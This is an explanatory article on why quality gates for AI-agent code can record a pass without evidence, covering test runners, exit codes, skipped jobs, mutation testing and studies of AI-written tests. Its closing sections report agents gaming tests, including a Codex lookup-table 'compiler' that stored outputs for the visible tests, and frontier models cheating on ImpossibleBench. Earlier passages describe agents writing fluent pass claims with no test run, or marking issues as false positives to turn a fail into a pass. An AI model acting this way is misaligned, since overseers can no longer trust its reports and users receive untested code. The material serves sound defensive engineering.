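# AI-drafted tests and quality gates: when a gate is marked passed without evidence that anything ran

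## Tests, quality gates and what counts as evidence

A quality gate is a rule in a software pipeline that lets a change proceed only if specified checks have passed. Most of these checks are tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare what it does with what it should do. Until recently, people wrote the software and the tests and looked at the results. AI coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands for a developer, can now do all of this. With the right connector, they can also write to the records a gate relies on. A gate can then show a pass when no test ran, when the test ran on an older version of the code, or when the test could not have failed.

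### Tests and oracles

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, split a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the program's output, and the oracle, which decides whether that output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is harder because it needs a source for the right answer. In their example, a function that checks for leap years returns false for 1900. This is correct because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, but a test can confirm it only if whoever wrote the test knew that rule. A language model can write an oracle, or act as one by judging an output directly.

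Take a refund function in a shop's software. The shop's rule is that any refund above 500 dollars needs a manager's approval.

```python
def refund(amount, manager_approved):
    if amount > 500 and not manager_approved:
        return "held"
    return "paid"
```

The function takes a refund amount and a yes-or-no value for manager approval. It holds the refund if the amount exceeds 500 dollars and no manager has approved it; otherwise it pays. A simple test calls the function with 600 dollars and no approval, and asserts that the result equals "held". The call supplies the input, and the assertion is the oracle. A project's tests together form its test suite.

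### Runners, revisions and gates

A runner is the program or service that executes the tests and reports their results. When it finishes, it returns a number called the exit code to the operating system, and other programs use that number to decide what to do next. By convention, zero means success. For pytest, a common Python runner, *Exit codes* lists 0 when all collected tests passed, 1 when some failed, 3 when the runner had an internal error, and 5 when it found no tests. A program that checks only whether the exit code is zero treats all the other results alike, even though a failed test gives information about the code being tested, while an internal error is a problem in the runner and leaves the state of that code unknown.

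A developer can also mark a test so that the runner skips it, for instance because it needs a database that the machine does not have. A skipped test is neither a pass nor a fail, but the code-hosting service GitHub reports the status of a skipped job (a group of steps in an automated run) as "Success", according to GitHub's *Status checks*.

Developers keep code in a version-control system, which stores each saved state as a commit and gives it an identifier. A revision is one exact version of the code, identified by its commit or by a cryptographic digest, a short string computed from the contents. The digest changes if even one character changes. To add commits to the main version, a developer or an agent opens a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect and discuss before they merge it.

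Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing every proposed change, normally on a separate machine. Continuous delivery (CD) then moves the change towards production. Teams define these runs in configuration files that set out the triggers, steps and conditions, as Ghaleb (2026) describes in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*. On GitHub, those files sit in the same repository as the code they check, so anyone who can propose a change to the code can usually propose one to the checks as well.

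The quality gate comes after the test runner. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, part of the manual for the code-analysis product SonarQube, defines a gate as a set of conditions that together determine whether a project is ready for release. According to Microsoft's *Use release gates to protect quality*, quality-assurance departments typically did this work in the past, using documents and guidelines. On GitHub, a gate is often a required status check, and nobody can merge the pull request into the protected branch until the check has a passing state. Such a gate looks up a recorded state rather than examining the code, so it can be no more reliable than the process that recorded that state.

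### What a coding agent does, and where it touches the gate

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add the approval rule to the refund function. The agent reads the request, searches the project for the refund code, edits the function, writes a test file, runs the suite and reads the output. If a test fails, it edits again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, groups these steps into three phases that blend into one another and repeat: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops work on a normal request when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. An optional setting lets a fresh model that did not do the work decide when to stop.

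The cycle ends with the agent's report, its own account of what it did and checked, such as a closing message or a pull request description. The runner, not the agent, produces the execution record, which lists the checks that ran, the revision they ran on and their results. A statement in the report is an unsupported claim if the agent's own records contradict it or do not establish it. Researchers who have compared reports with session logs have found such claims in real work.

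Anthropic's lesson *Give Claude a feedback loop* tells engineering teams to have the agent run its checks before it reports a task complete, and paste the output. Pasted output is partly a report and partly a record, because the text may well have come from the runner, but the agent chose what to paste and when. The record itself is in the session log, where Claude Code stores each tool result, or in the check run attached to the pull request.

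Besides writing the code that a gate checks, an agent can help define the gate, starting with the acceptance criteria, the written conditions that a finished change must satisfy. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, describe language models that turn interviews and tickets into acceptance criteria and then propose the tests. They treat both as drafts that people still have to review. If nobody does, the agent's work is judged by criteria and tests that the agent wrote.

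Agents also change the pipeline that runs the checks. Ghaleb counted 2,383 agent pull requests that changed CI/CD configuration files and 31,197 that did not, so about 7% changed them. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied only merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed application code and deployment infrastructure together. About 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests did this, and more than 70% of that group touched CI/CD files. Soualhi and Suleiman argue that because such a change alters the workflow that validates it, passing checks provide "zero independent assurance of build integrity". Human review could provide that assurance, but in their matched samples between 43% and 56% of these pull requests were merged without a comment or review from anyone other than the author.

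Neither study measured how often an edit made a check weaker, and many such edits are probably routine. Ghaleb reports that automated runs succeeded about equally often with a CI/CD change (75.6%) and without one (74.9%), and interprets this as a sign of reliability. The comparison cannot show whether the edits weakened checks, because each CI/CD change was tested by the pipeline it had edited.

The last step is recording the result. Qase, a service where teams keep their test cases and results, has a connector that lets an AI assistant read and write both; Anthropic's *Qase Test Management* lists a tool called "qase_result_record" among its functions. SonarQube has a similar connector, and Sonar explains that an agent can use it to look up the status of a quality gate and to mark an issue as a false positive. If the gate requires that no new issues remain, marking issues as false positives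 can turn a fail into a pass with no change to the code. On GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check. Since December 2021, repository owners have been able to tie a required check to one named app, so that a status from another app or from a user blocks the merge, as GitHub announced in *Ensure required status checks provided by the intended app*. Required checks that already existed kept accepting a status from any app until someone changed the setting.

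### Four statements that are easy to confuse

The agent might finish its work on the refund function by reporting, "I added tests for the approval rule and they all pass." A busy reader could think this establishes any of four things.

Anyone can confirm that a test exists by opening its file in the repository, but the file alone is not evidence that anything ran.

To confirm that the refund test ran, the reader needs output from the runner that lists it by name. If the agent saved the test as `refund_checks.py`, pytest won't collect it, because by default it collects only files whose names begin with `test_` or end with `_test.py`. Pytest then runs the rest of the suite and returns exit code 0. "All tests pass" is true of the tests that ran, but they didn't include the refund test.

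*The test passed on this revision.* The file now has the right name, and the test runs at ten o'clock and passes. At five past ten the agent tidies the function and mistakenly changes 500 to 5000. The test did pass, but on a version of the code that nobody is going to release. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) includes the revision in the question that defines an oracle: "should test t have passed or failed on revision R?" Some gates require a result to match the current revision. When an outside service sends a check result to GitLab, another code-hosting platform, GitLab accepts it only if it refers to the newest commit on the branch.

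*The requirement is met.* Suppose the agent had misread the request from the start, written 5000 into the function, and then derived its tests from that function. One test asserts that the shop pays a 600-dollar refund without approval. The test runs and passes on the revision the team will release, and a genuine execution record proves it, but the code still breaks the shop's rule. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of oracle implementation-derived. It treats the code's current behavior as correct, so it catches later changes but misses existing faults. A specification-derived oracle would have taken the 500 from the shop's written rule.

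Even a correct function with a correct test may leave the requirement unmet. If the web page that calls the function sets the approval value to "yes" for every clerk, large refunds go out unapproved, and testing the function by itself won't reveal the problem. Code can also satisfy a requirement that nobody has tested. An execution record can establish that a test ran and passed on a given revision, but not that it was the right test.

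### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams commonly judge a test suite by its coverage. Line coverage is the share of the program's executable lines that the tests run. It is cheap to compute and easy to write into a gate ("at least 80%"), but it only shows that the lines ran. Here is a test that reaches every line of the refund function:

```python
def test_refund():
    assert refund(600, False) is not None
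    assert refund(100, False) is not None
```

The first call runs the line that holds a refund and the second runs the line that pays one, so line coverage is 100%. But the oracle checks only that the function returned some value.

Mutation testing puts a suite like this on trial. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many of them the tests detect. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test that fails on the mutant after passing on the original has killed it. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed, which leaves out changes that make no difference to the program's behaviour. Five mutants of the refund function give these answers:

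| Version of the function | 600 dollars, no approval | 100 dollars, no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | held | paid |
| "Greater than" becomes "less than" | paid | held |
| 500 becomes 5000 | paid | paid |
| "Not" removed before the approval value | paid | paid |
| "And" becomes "or" | held | held |
| The first answer becomes "paid" | paid | paid |

Every mutant gets at least one of the two refunds wrong. The test still passes on all five because "paid" and "held" are both values, so its mutation score is zero. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from the correct one. It detects the fault only if the oracle flags that output as wrong, so the refund test triggers all five faults but detects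 none of them.

If the two assertions are replaced with ones that check for "held" at 600 dollars and "paid" at 100, the test kills all five mutants, though line coverage stays the same. A sixth mutant, which changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", still survives because it only affects refunds of exactly 500 dollars. Catching it requires adding that amount as a test input, because better assertions on the existing inputs can't detect it.

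Gaps of both kinds turn up in ordinary software. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) reversed the decisions that tests had exercised in eleven open-source Java projects, one outcome at a time. For 18% of the covered outcomes, no test failed. They examined 22 of these cases by hand. Half needed a new input rather than a stronger assertion, and in about a third the reversal didn't change the program's results, so the 18% is not purely a count of weak tests.

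When the task is to fix a bug, checking whether a test can fail takes less work than mutation testing, because the code already contains a fault for the test to detect. Anthropic recommends having the agent write the test first, run it on the still-broken code and confirm that it fails for the expected reason, and then barring the agent from editing the test.

Mutation testing uses the existing code as its reference, so a high mutation score doesn't show that the code is correct. If the refund function uses 5000 where the correct value is different, and its tests also expect 5000, those tests can kill every mutant and still enforce the wrong rule.

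### Two remedies

One remedy is to require execution records, so that a gate can be marked passed only when the runner's output shows which checks ran, on which revision and with what result. The other is independent verification, which means having the work judged by a person, program or model that does not share the builder's context, tests or incentives. Some standards for safety-critical software required such verification long before agents wrote code.

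## How a gate can record a pass when nothing was tested

Several steps lie between the test file for the refund rule and a merge. The test runner searches the project for test files, selects some and runs them. It reduces the results to an exit code and usually also writes a longer report. The CI service turns the exit code into a status and attaches it to a commit. The gate looks up that status and allows or blocks the merge. Each step receives only what the previous step passed on, so if an early step omits a fact, such as that the runner found no tests, that fact never reaches the gate. Some gates bypass these steps and rely on the agent's own account.

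### Relying on the agent's account

A gate may check only what an agent wrote about the tests. For example, a person might tick "tests passed" on a release checklist after reading the agent's summary, or a script might search pull request descriptions for "all tests pass". An agent can write that the tests passed whether or not the suite ran, so either gate can record a pass when nothing was tested.

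Claude Code's optional goal command is more careful because it lets a second model decide when to stop. The developer states a condition, for example that all tests in one folder pass, and the second model checks it after each turn. According to Anthropic, this model runs no commands and reads no files, and judges only what the agent has brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises developers to name a check whose output will appear there, such as "npm test exits 0". But if that output is incomplete, or older than the last edit, the second model can't run the tests again. It also decides only when to stop the session, which is a much smaller decision than releasing the code.

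If an agent fills in a status field, the field records the agent's claim, just as a written sentence would. It looks more reliable than a sentence because it holds one of a few fixed values and other programs can act on it. GitHub lets anyone with write permission set a status, so an agent working with such a user's credentials may be able to set one too.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes dividing the work among three owners. The agent owns the proposed change, a separate controller owns the environment where checks run, and a release controller changes the release state only after it receives an acceptable result. This prevents the agent from writing "passed" into the field itself or choosing which results to report. Without this separation, an agent could copy 230 genuine passes into a test-management system and leave out 10 failures, producing a misleading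 record even though every entry is true.

### Empty runs and skipped jobs

A gate that requires exit code 0 from pytest will reject an empty run, which returns 5. Some teams don't want that, and pytest's documentation refers them to a plugin that can change the exit code. Jest, a widely used JavaScript test runner, has a `--passWithNoTests` option that lets a run pass when Jest finds no test files.

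Such settings have ordinary uses. A company may keep forty packages in one repository and run the same test command in each, including a package of icons that has nothing to test. Without the setting, that package would fail every build. But if someone later renames a folder and the runner can no longer find the two hundred tests in another package, that package will also pass, even though none of its tests ran.

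Developers also often save time by running only part of a suite. Jest can run only the tests related to changed files, only those whose names match a pattern, or one machine's share of a suite split across several machines. A small mistake can leave the selection empty. In an example from Jest's manual, a developer asks for the exact path `__tests__/t` when the file is `__tests__/t1.test.js`, and Jest prints "No tests found". If an agent runs only the tests with "refund" in their names and then reports that "the tests pass", it may have run only a few tests, or none.

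On GitHub, the effect of a skip depends on where the team wrote the condition. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* distinguishes three cases:

| What GitHub skips | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|
| A whole workflow, because of a path filter, a branch filter or a commit message | The check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge |
| One job, because its own condition was false | The job reports "Success" |
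| One job, because a job it depends on failed | The job may not block the merge |

A team that wants tests to run only when code has changed can therefore get opposite results depending on where it sets that rule. The last row is the least intuitive. Suppose a "build" job compiles the program, a "test" job depends on it, and the team has made only "test" a required check. If the build fails, GitHub skips the tests and counts the skipped check as successful, so the test requirement no longer blocks merging. GitHub advises adding a condition that makes the required job run even when an earlier one has failed.

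CircleCI, another CI service, used to report skipped jobs to GitHub as failures. In 2025 it announced that it would report them as successes, to match GitHub's definition, but postponed the change after user feedback, as CircleCI's *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* records. It later decided to send no status for skipped jobs, so GitHub keeps waiting if the check is required. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* gives as one reason that required checks must actually run and pass.

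It is often right to skip tests. Correcting a spelling mistake in the manual doesn't require running the payment tests. But when "success" can mean that a test passed, wasn't needed, or couldn't start, the gate can't distinguish among them.

### Checks that stop before the assertion

Suppose the refund test has to load an order from a database before it calls the function, and the database isn't running. The test stops with an error on its first line and never reaches the assertion. The result is unknown, neither a pass nor a fail, and whether it blocks a release depends on the gate's rule.

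Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, examined a release gate that read such results as passes for about two weeks. One of its rules was equivalent to this:

```python
finished = [c for c in cases if c.result is not None]
violations = [c for c in finished if c.result == "violation"]
passed = len(violations) == 0
```

The first line keeps only the cases that produced a result, which excludes any case that stopped with an error. If every case stops with an error, the rule counts zero violations among zero cases and passes the run.

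A second rule in the same gate failed for a different reason. It combined the results into a single value, which was true, false, or a placeholder for "no answer" if nothing had run, and blocked the release only if that value was false. The placeholder isn't false, so the release went ahead. Jeon changed the rule to block the release unless the value was true, which changes the outcome only when there is no answer.

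A test suite with no tests can pass because, in logic, any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. Jeon traces the problem to formal definitions of testing under which a suite passes if the program behaves acceptably on every test in it. Jeon found that earlier work on vacuous passes, which hold for an empty or irrelevant reason, did not discuss the empty suite.

The same logic can occur in a single test. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that passed if one section of a program's output contained nothing outside a set of expected items. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so the test found no unexpected items and passed. The test had saved the program's exit code, which would have revealed the crash, but never checked it.

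A pipe can also hide a failing exit code. Developers often write `pytest | tee results.txt` to send pytest's output to both the screen and a file. By default, common shells return the exit code of the last command in the pipeline, here `tee`, which only copies text and nearly always succeeds. The gate can therefore receive a zero even when pytest fails. Jarmak lists this and report generators that create an empty file among the reasons not to trust a zero by itself, and recommends that the gate also check the number of tests and the contents of the results file.

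### Results from an earlier revision

A pass may be genuine but belong to code that has since changed. GitHub prevents the simplest case by requiring that required checks pass on the latest commit. Test-management entries and tickets often have no such rule. Jarmak points out that if an entry names only the task or the branch, the result for the old code can be applied to the changed code. Jarmak's rule is that a pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference.

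A merge can cause the same problem without anyone editing the tested branch. Suppose one pull request changes the refund function to take amounts in cents, so the approval limit becomes 50,000. Another, started earlier, adds a page that calls the function with 600 for a 600-dollar refund. Each passes its tests on its own branch, and they merge without a conflict because they change different files. The combined program, which no runner has tested, treats the 600 as six dollars and pays it without approval.

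GitHub lets a team require that a branch be up to date before it merges. The author of the second pull request would then have to bring in the change to cents, and the checks would have to pass on the combined code. That would catch the fault if some test covers the new page.

### A suite of 240 tests

Suppose the shop's full suite has 240 tests. One gate uses the rule "no failures" and another uses "240 executed and no failures". The table applies both rules to a full run, a run that found no tests, and a run that stopped after 90 because the machine ran out of memory.

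| Run | Executed | Failed | "No failures" | "240 executed and no failures" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 240 | 0 | pass | pass |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | pass | fail |
| Stopped early | 90 | 0 | pass | fail |

The looser rule depends only on the number of failures, which is zero in all three runs. Switching to a pass rate doesn't necessarily help, because the rate depends on the denominator. Ninety passes is 100% of 90 executed tests but 37.5% of 240 expected tests. For the empty run, dividing passes by executed tests gives zero over zero, so the outcome depends on whether and how the programmer handled that case.

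The stricter rule needs a source for the number 240. Jeon derives the expected count from the case definitions, because a number typed into the gate goes out of date as soon as someone adds a case. That works less well if the agent can edit the definitions. If it deletes 30 tests, the expected count falls to 210 and the gate passes a run of 210. The team would have to catch the deletion separately, for instance by comparing the count with the one on the main branch. Deliberate skips can also make the gate fail. If 12 tests run only on Windows and the CI machine uses Linux, 228 will execute, and every run will fail until the team lists those 12 as expected skips.

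Jeon also recommends testing the gate on a run in which nothing executes. Ordinary test runs, where every case produces a result, never expose this kind of fault. Jeon reports eleven tests for the repaired rule, six of which failed when run against the old one.

### A gate with three outcomes

The stricter rule returns "fail" both when a test finds a fault and when the machine runs out of memory. A developer who sees that result doesn't know whether to repair the code or rerun the tests.

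Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a gate with a third outcome. AgentAssay is a framework for testing AI agents, whose behavior varies from run to run, so it tries each scenario many times and returns one of three verdicts. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 79%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". With 180 successes in 200 trials, the lower end of the interval is just above 85% and the verdict is "pass". The gate combines the verdict on the whole suite with a measure of coverage, which here means how much of the agent's range of tools, decisions and situations the trials exercised:

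```text
deploy   if the verdict is "pass" and coverage is at least the minimum
block    if the verdict is "fail"
manual   if the verdict is "inconclusive" or coverage is below the minimum
```

"Manual" means that a person decides. Bhardwaj's inconclusive verdict comes from too few trials, whereas an unknown result comes from a check that never finished, but the same design handles both. For an ordinary suite, let N be the number of tests expected, E the number executed and F the number that failed:

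```text
deploy             if E = N and F = 0
block              if F > 0
refer to a person  if E < N and F = 0
```

If one of the 90 tests had failed before the machine ran out of memory, the gate would have blocked, because a single real failure is enough to block it.

An empty run can pass even in a design with three outcomes. In AgentAssay, a suite passes if every scenario in it passes, so a suite with no scenarios also passes. With no trials, the agent has used none of its tools and coverage is zero, so the coverage condition sends the change to a person if the team has set the minimum above zero.

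A gate that can only deploy or block must treat an unknown result, where evidence is missing, as either a pass or a fail. Jeon calls this "a two-symbol alphabet asked to carry three states". A rule that blocks only when there is a failure treats unknown results as passes, while a rule that deploys only when there is a success treats them as fails.

Recording unrun tests as failures also distorts the record, though it is safer for a release. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) examined 56 tasks that software agents had apparently failed without an explicit error. In 34 the tests had never run, and in another 10 all the tests had passed. So most of these recorded failures were not evidence that the agent's code was wrong.

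The rest of the pipeline also has to preserve the third outcome. AgentAssay returns exit code 0 for "deploy", 1 for "block" and 2 for "manual". Bhardwaj notes that CI systems treat any nonzero code as a failure, although a team can configure 2 as a warning. In pytest, 2 means the user interrupted the run, so the next program must also take into account which tool returned the code.

### Block, rerun or ask

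How a gate should handle an unknown result depends partly on how much disruption a team will accept. Jeon lets an unknown result fail the build. Bhardwaj sends an inconclusive verdict to a person, because teams may accept such results with human oversight rather than block every deployment. Jarmak would keep the change where it is and repeat the check, without counting the incident for or against the code.

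Suppose that holding a change and rerunning the tests takes ten minutes, and that one in a hundred changes with missing results contains a fault the tests would have caught. If such a fault takes eight hours to fix, letting these changes through adds an average of 4.8 minutes of repair time per change, which is less than the delay. If it takes twenty hours, the average is 12 minutes and blocking takes less time. On these invented figures, a team could reasonably let through a change to an internal dashboard but not one to the refund function.

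Missing results are often not the isolated accidents that the calculation assumes. A renamed folder or a database that never starts will leave every run without results until someone notices, and a gate that lets unknown results through gives nobody a reason to look. That is a strong argument for blocking by default, at least on the path to release. Jeon applied the strict rule only in the CI environment, so that developers working offline could still run the checks on their own machines.

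Blocking too often creates another problem, because people start to ignore the gate or find a way around it. *Bounded Loops* mentions a test that failed on every run, for a correct reason that nobody read. Automatically rerunning the check avoids some of this blocking. Jarmak cites Ge and Zhang's study of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran only 3.2% of builds, but about two-thirds of those gave a different outcome on the same commit. Developers presumably reran the builds they already suspected, so the two-thirds figure doesn't apply to builds in general.

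Repeating a check until it passes can produce a false pass. If a faulty change fails its test four times out of five, it has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least once in three runs. Jarmak therefore wants every attempt recorded, and distinguishes repeating a check because the machine failed from repeating it because the result was unwelcome.

Referring the change to a person helps only if that person reviews it. Many of the merged pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied had no review from anyone but the author. If referrals also go unreviewed, the third outcome delays deployment without adding a check.

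### What changes when an agent is the author

All of these weaknesses can occur without an AI agent, though agents make them more likely to matter. Jeon's gate passed empty runs because of its own decision rule, and people ticked checklists without reading logs long before agents wrote code.

One reason is how well agents write. A colleague who hasn't run the tests will often be vague about them, and a reader can notice that. Jarmak observes that a compiler doesn't assert success when it has failed, whereas an agent can, "fluently and in detail". An agent's summary of a run that executed nothing can be as long and well organised as a summary of 240 passes.

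Agents also produce a lot of work. Jarmak cites a report by engineers at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that their agent system wrote 25 to 35% of the merged pull requests in one of its repositories. That system has four outcomes for a run (success, flawed, blocked and manual), and a human maintainer approves every merge. Without such precautions, more untested changes get through as a team merges more. If one run in 200 tests nothing and the gate passes it, a team that merges 20 changes a week will let an untested one through about every ten weeks. At 400 changes a week, it will let through two every week, and its reviewers will have less time for each change.

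The third difference is that one agent often does both the work and the record-keeping. When a developer writes the code, a colleague maintains the pipeline and a tester fills in the results, one person's mistake may conflict with the others' work. An agent that chooses the test command, reads the output, writes the summary and updates the test-management system can carry the same mistake through all four steps. If it wrongly assumes that pytest collected `refund_checks.py`, its summary, the ticked acceptance criterion and the "passed" entry will all agree, even without any deception. Jeon describes a similar problem in a database project, where the table's declaration, the starting data file and the program that generated it were all consistent with one another, but the declaration listed three columns while the live table had eight.

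## Experiments on the tests that AI writes

Suppose the runner executed all 240 tests on the revision that the shop will release, and none failed. The gate's pass may still be worth little if an agent wrote both the refund function and its tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) give three reasons.

The code and the tests may share the same misreading of the specification. For example, an agent might misread the approval limit as 5,000 dollars and use that figure in both.

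The visible tests may have become the target. An agent that edits until the tests pass will stop at any program that passes them, and many such programs don't meet the requirement.

The builder may also have missed some cases when writing the tests. The code can still be correct, but if no test tries a refund of exactly 500 dollars, a pass is no evidence that the code handles that amount correctly, and a later change can break that case unnoticed.

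These problems need different remedies. Hiding some tests from the agent helps when it is aiming to pass the tests rather than meet the specification, but does little when the agent misreads the specification and whoever wrote the hidden tests misread it the same way.

### One misreading in both code and tests

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how faulty code affects the tests a model writes next. They had five language models solve small Python tasks from three public benchmarks, ten times each, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, because those faults are easy to find, and for each task kept the remaining solution whose fault was hardest to find. Then they asked the model for tests, either right after the faulty code in the same conversation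 or in a fresh conversation that included only the task description.

Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did worse when they could see the code, by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. In a related comparison, giving a model both the description and the code improved its result by only 1.9 points over the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't make up the difference.

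Line coverage averaged above 95% in both conditions, so both kinds of suite would have passed a coverage gate. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, which suggests that their advantage came from better assertions rather than better inputs.

The tasks were short and several of the models were small, but the faults were mistakes that models had really made, which is rare in experiments of this kind. Even the better method missed three in four of these faults, though the selection favored hard ones.

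A fresh conversation can't remove a misreading that the model makes every time. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. The researchers ran each suite against a correct program by a human developer and against wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed the wrong programs |
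|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Fable 5's test suites caught 13% of that model's own wrong programs and rejected the correct program 44% of the time. One would expect this pattern if the model's code and tests shared the same misreading, but the 13% figure comes from only seven repositories and has a confidence interval of 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites caught most of the wrong programs, but they also rejected the correct one more than half the time.

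Many of these rejections probably come from false oracles, which reject correct behavior because they are based on a misreading of the specification. False oracles can't explain every rejection, since a test can also fail because of a bad setup, and between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run at all.

A single wrong test makes a suite reject a correct program. If 96% of an agent's tests are right and its errors are independent, a suite of 20 has about a 44% chance of containing no wrong test, and a suite of 100 has less than a 2% chance. When a wrong test fails, the failure at least prompts an investigation, but the agent may trust the test and change correct code to make it pass.

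### Tests that protect a fault

Many tools generate regression tests, which check that later changes don't alter existing behavior. These tests usually take their expected results from the current code, so if that code is already wrong, a test can pass on the faulty behavior and fail when someone fixes it.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 merged pull requests from the open-source Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They introduced small faults in and around the functions that each request changed. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write at least one test that detected it. That left more than 16,000 faulty versions that could have been merged undetected.

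Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it, but it never saw the correct version. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
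|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Can't tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise that error. A developer who later corrects the check will see this test fail and may conclude that the correction broke something.

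Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test through later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still caught their fault. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The project's own tests later caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

This is partly because these tools normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they repair or discard any test that reveals a fault. The experiment kept such tests to count them. An ordinary tool would have accepted the tests that passed on the faulty code, but between 11% and 29% of those enforced the fault.

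*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which kept a generated test only if it built, passed reliably and increased coverage. It then sent the test to an engineer for review. Sion and April note that most candidates failed at least one of the three filters. A test that expects faulty behavior can pass all of them.

Meta has since worked on generating tests that must detect faults. A 2025 system, which Charoosaei and colleagues describe among earlier work, creates mutants that represent particular kinds of fault and has a language model write tests to detect them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) covers tests generated when a code change arrives, to catch faults in that change.

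The experiment gave Haiku the code but not the requirement, so Haiku had almost no information about what the code was supposed to do. The results therefore apply to tests derived from an implementation, and a model with a written specification might do better. A larger model might also detect more faults, though Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that it could make the problem worse because it follows instructions better.

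### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests, where both sets derive from the same specification. Suppose an agent can see three tests of the refund function. A 600-dollar refund without approval must give "held", the same refund with approval must give "paid", and a 100-dollar refund without approval must give "paid". This function passes all three:

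```python
def refund(amount, manager_approved):
    if amount == 600 and not manager_approved:
        return "held"
    return "paid"
```

Five hidden tests use other amounts. The function should hold unapproved refunds of $501, $750 and $10,000, but it pays them. It correctly pays $500 without approval and $750 with approval. Its pass rate is 100% on the visible tests and 40% on the hidden ones, a gap of 60 percentage points.

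Sion and April count whole programs instead of single tests, which can give a very different number. If ten programs pass every visible test but each fails 1% of the hidden tests, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is 1 percentage point when counting tests. It is 100 points when counting programs, because no program passes the whole hidden suite.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tests to measure the gap on 30 tasks, from a 1,500-line parser for the JSON data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The benchmark supplied the visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. Agents worked on each task in repeated steps, with the visible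 tests as their score.

Every agent came close to a full score on the visible tests. The hidden tests separated the programs:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looked up stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

OpenAI's agent Codex produced the lookup table. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in 2,900 lines of code. The supposed compiler computed a hash of its input, found the matching entry and returned the stored output, so it could not handle any program outside those tests. An earlier step of the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the lookup table because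 it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. In a more common failure, the database's code for joining tables and its code for grouping rows each passed their own tests, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had introduced. The compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision failed mostly by accepting invalid programs, such as a function call with too many arguments. Its development had relied on a large suite of valid programs, so nothing had required it to reject invalid ones.

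Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning an agent raises its score without achieving the purpose behind it. The term fits the lookup table, but the other two look more like incomplete work that the visible tests didn't catch. All three would have looked nearly perfect at a release gate based only on the visible results.

The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, measured by the length of the reference program, although length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. However, on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where an agent can pass only by cheating, frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

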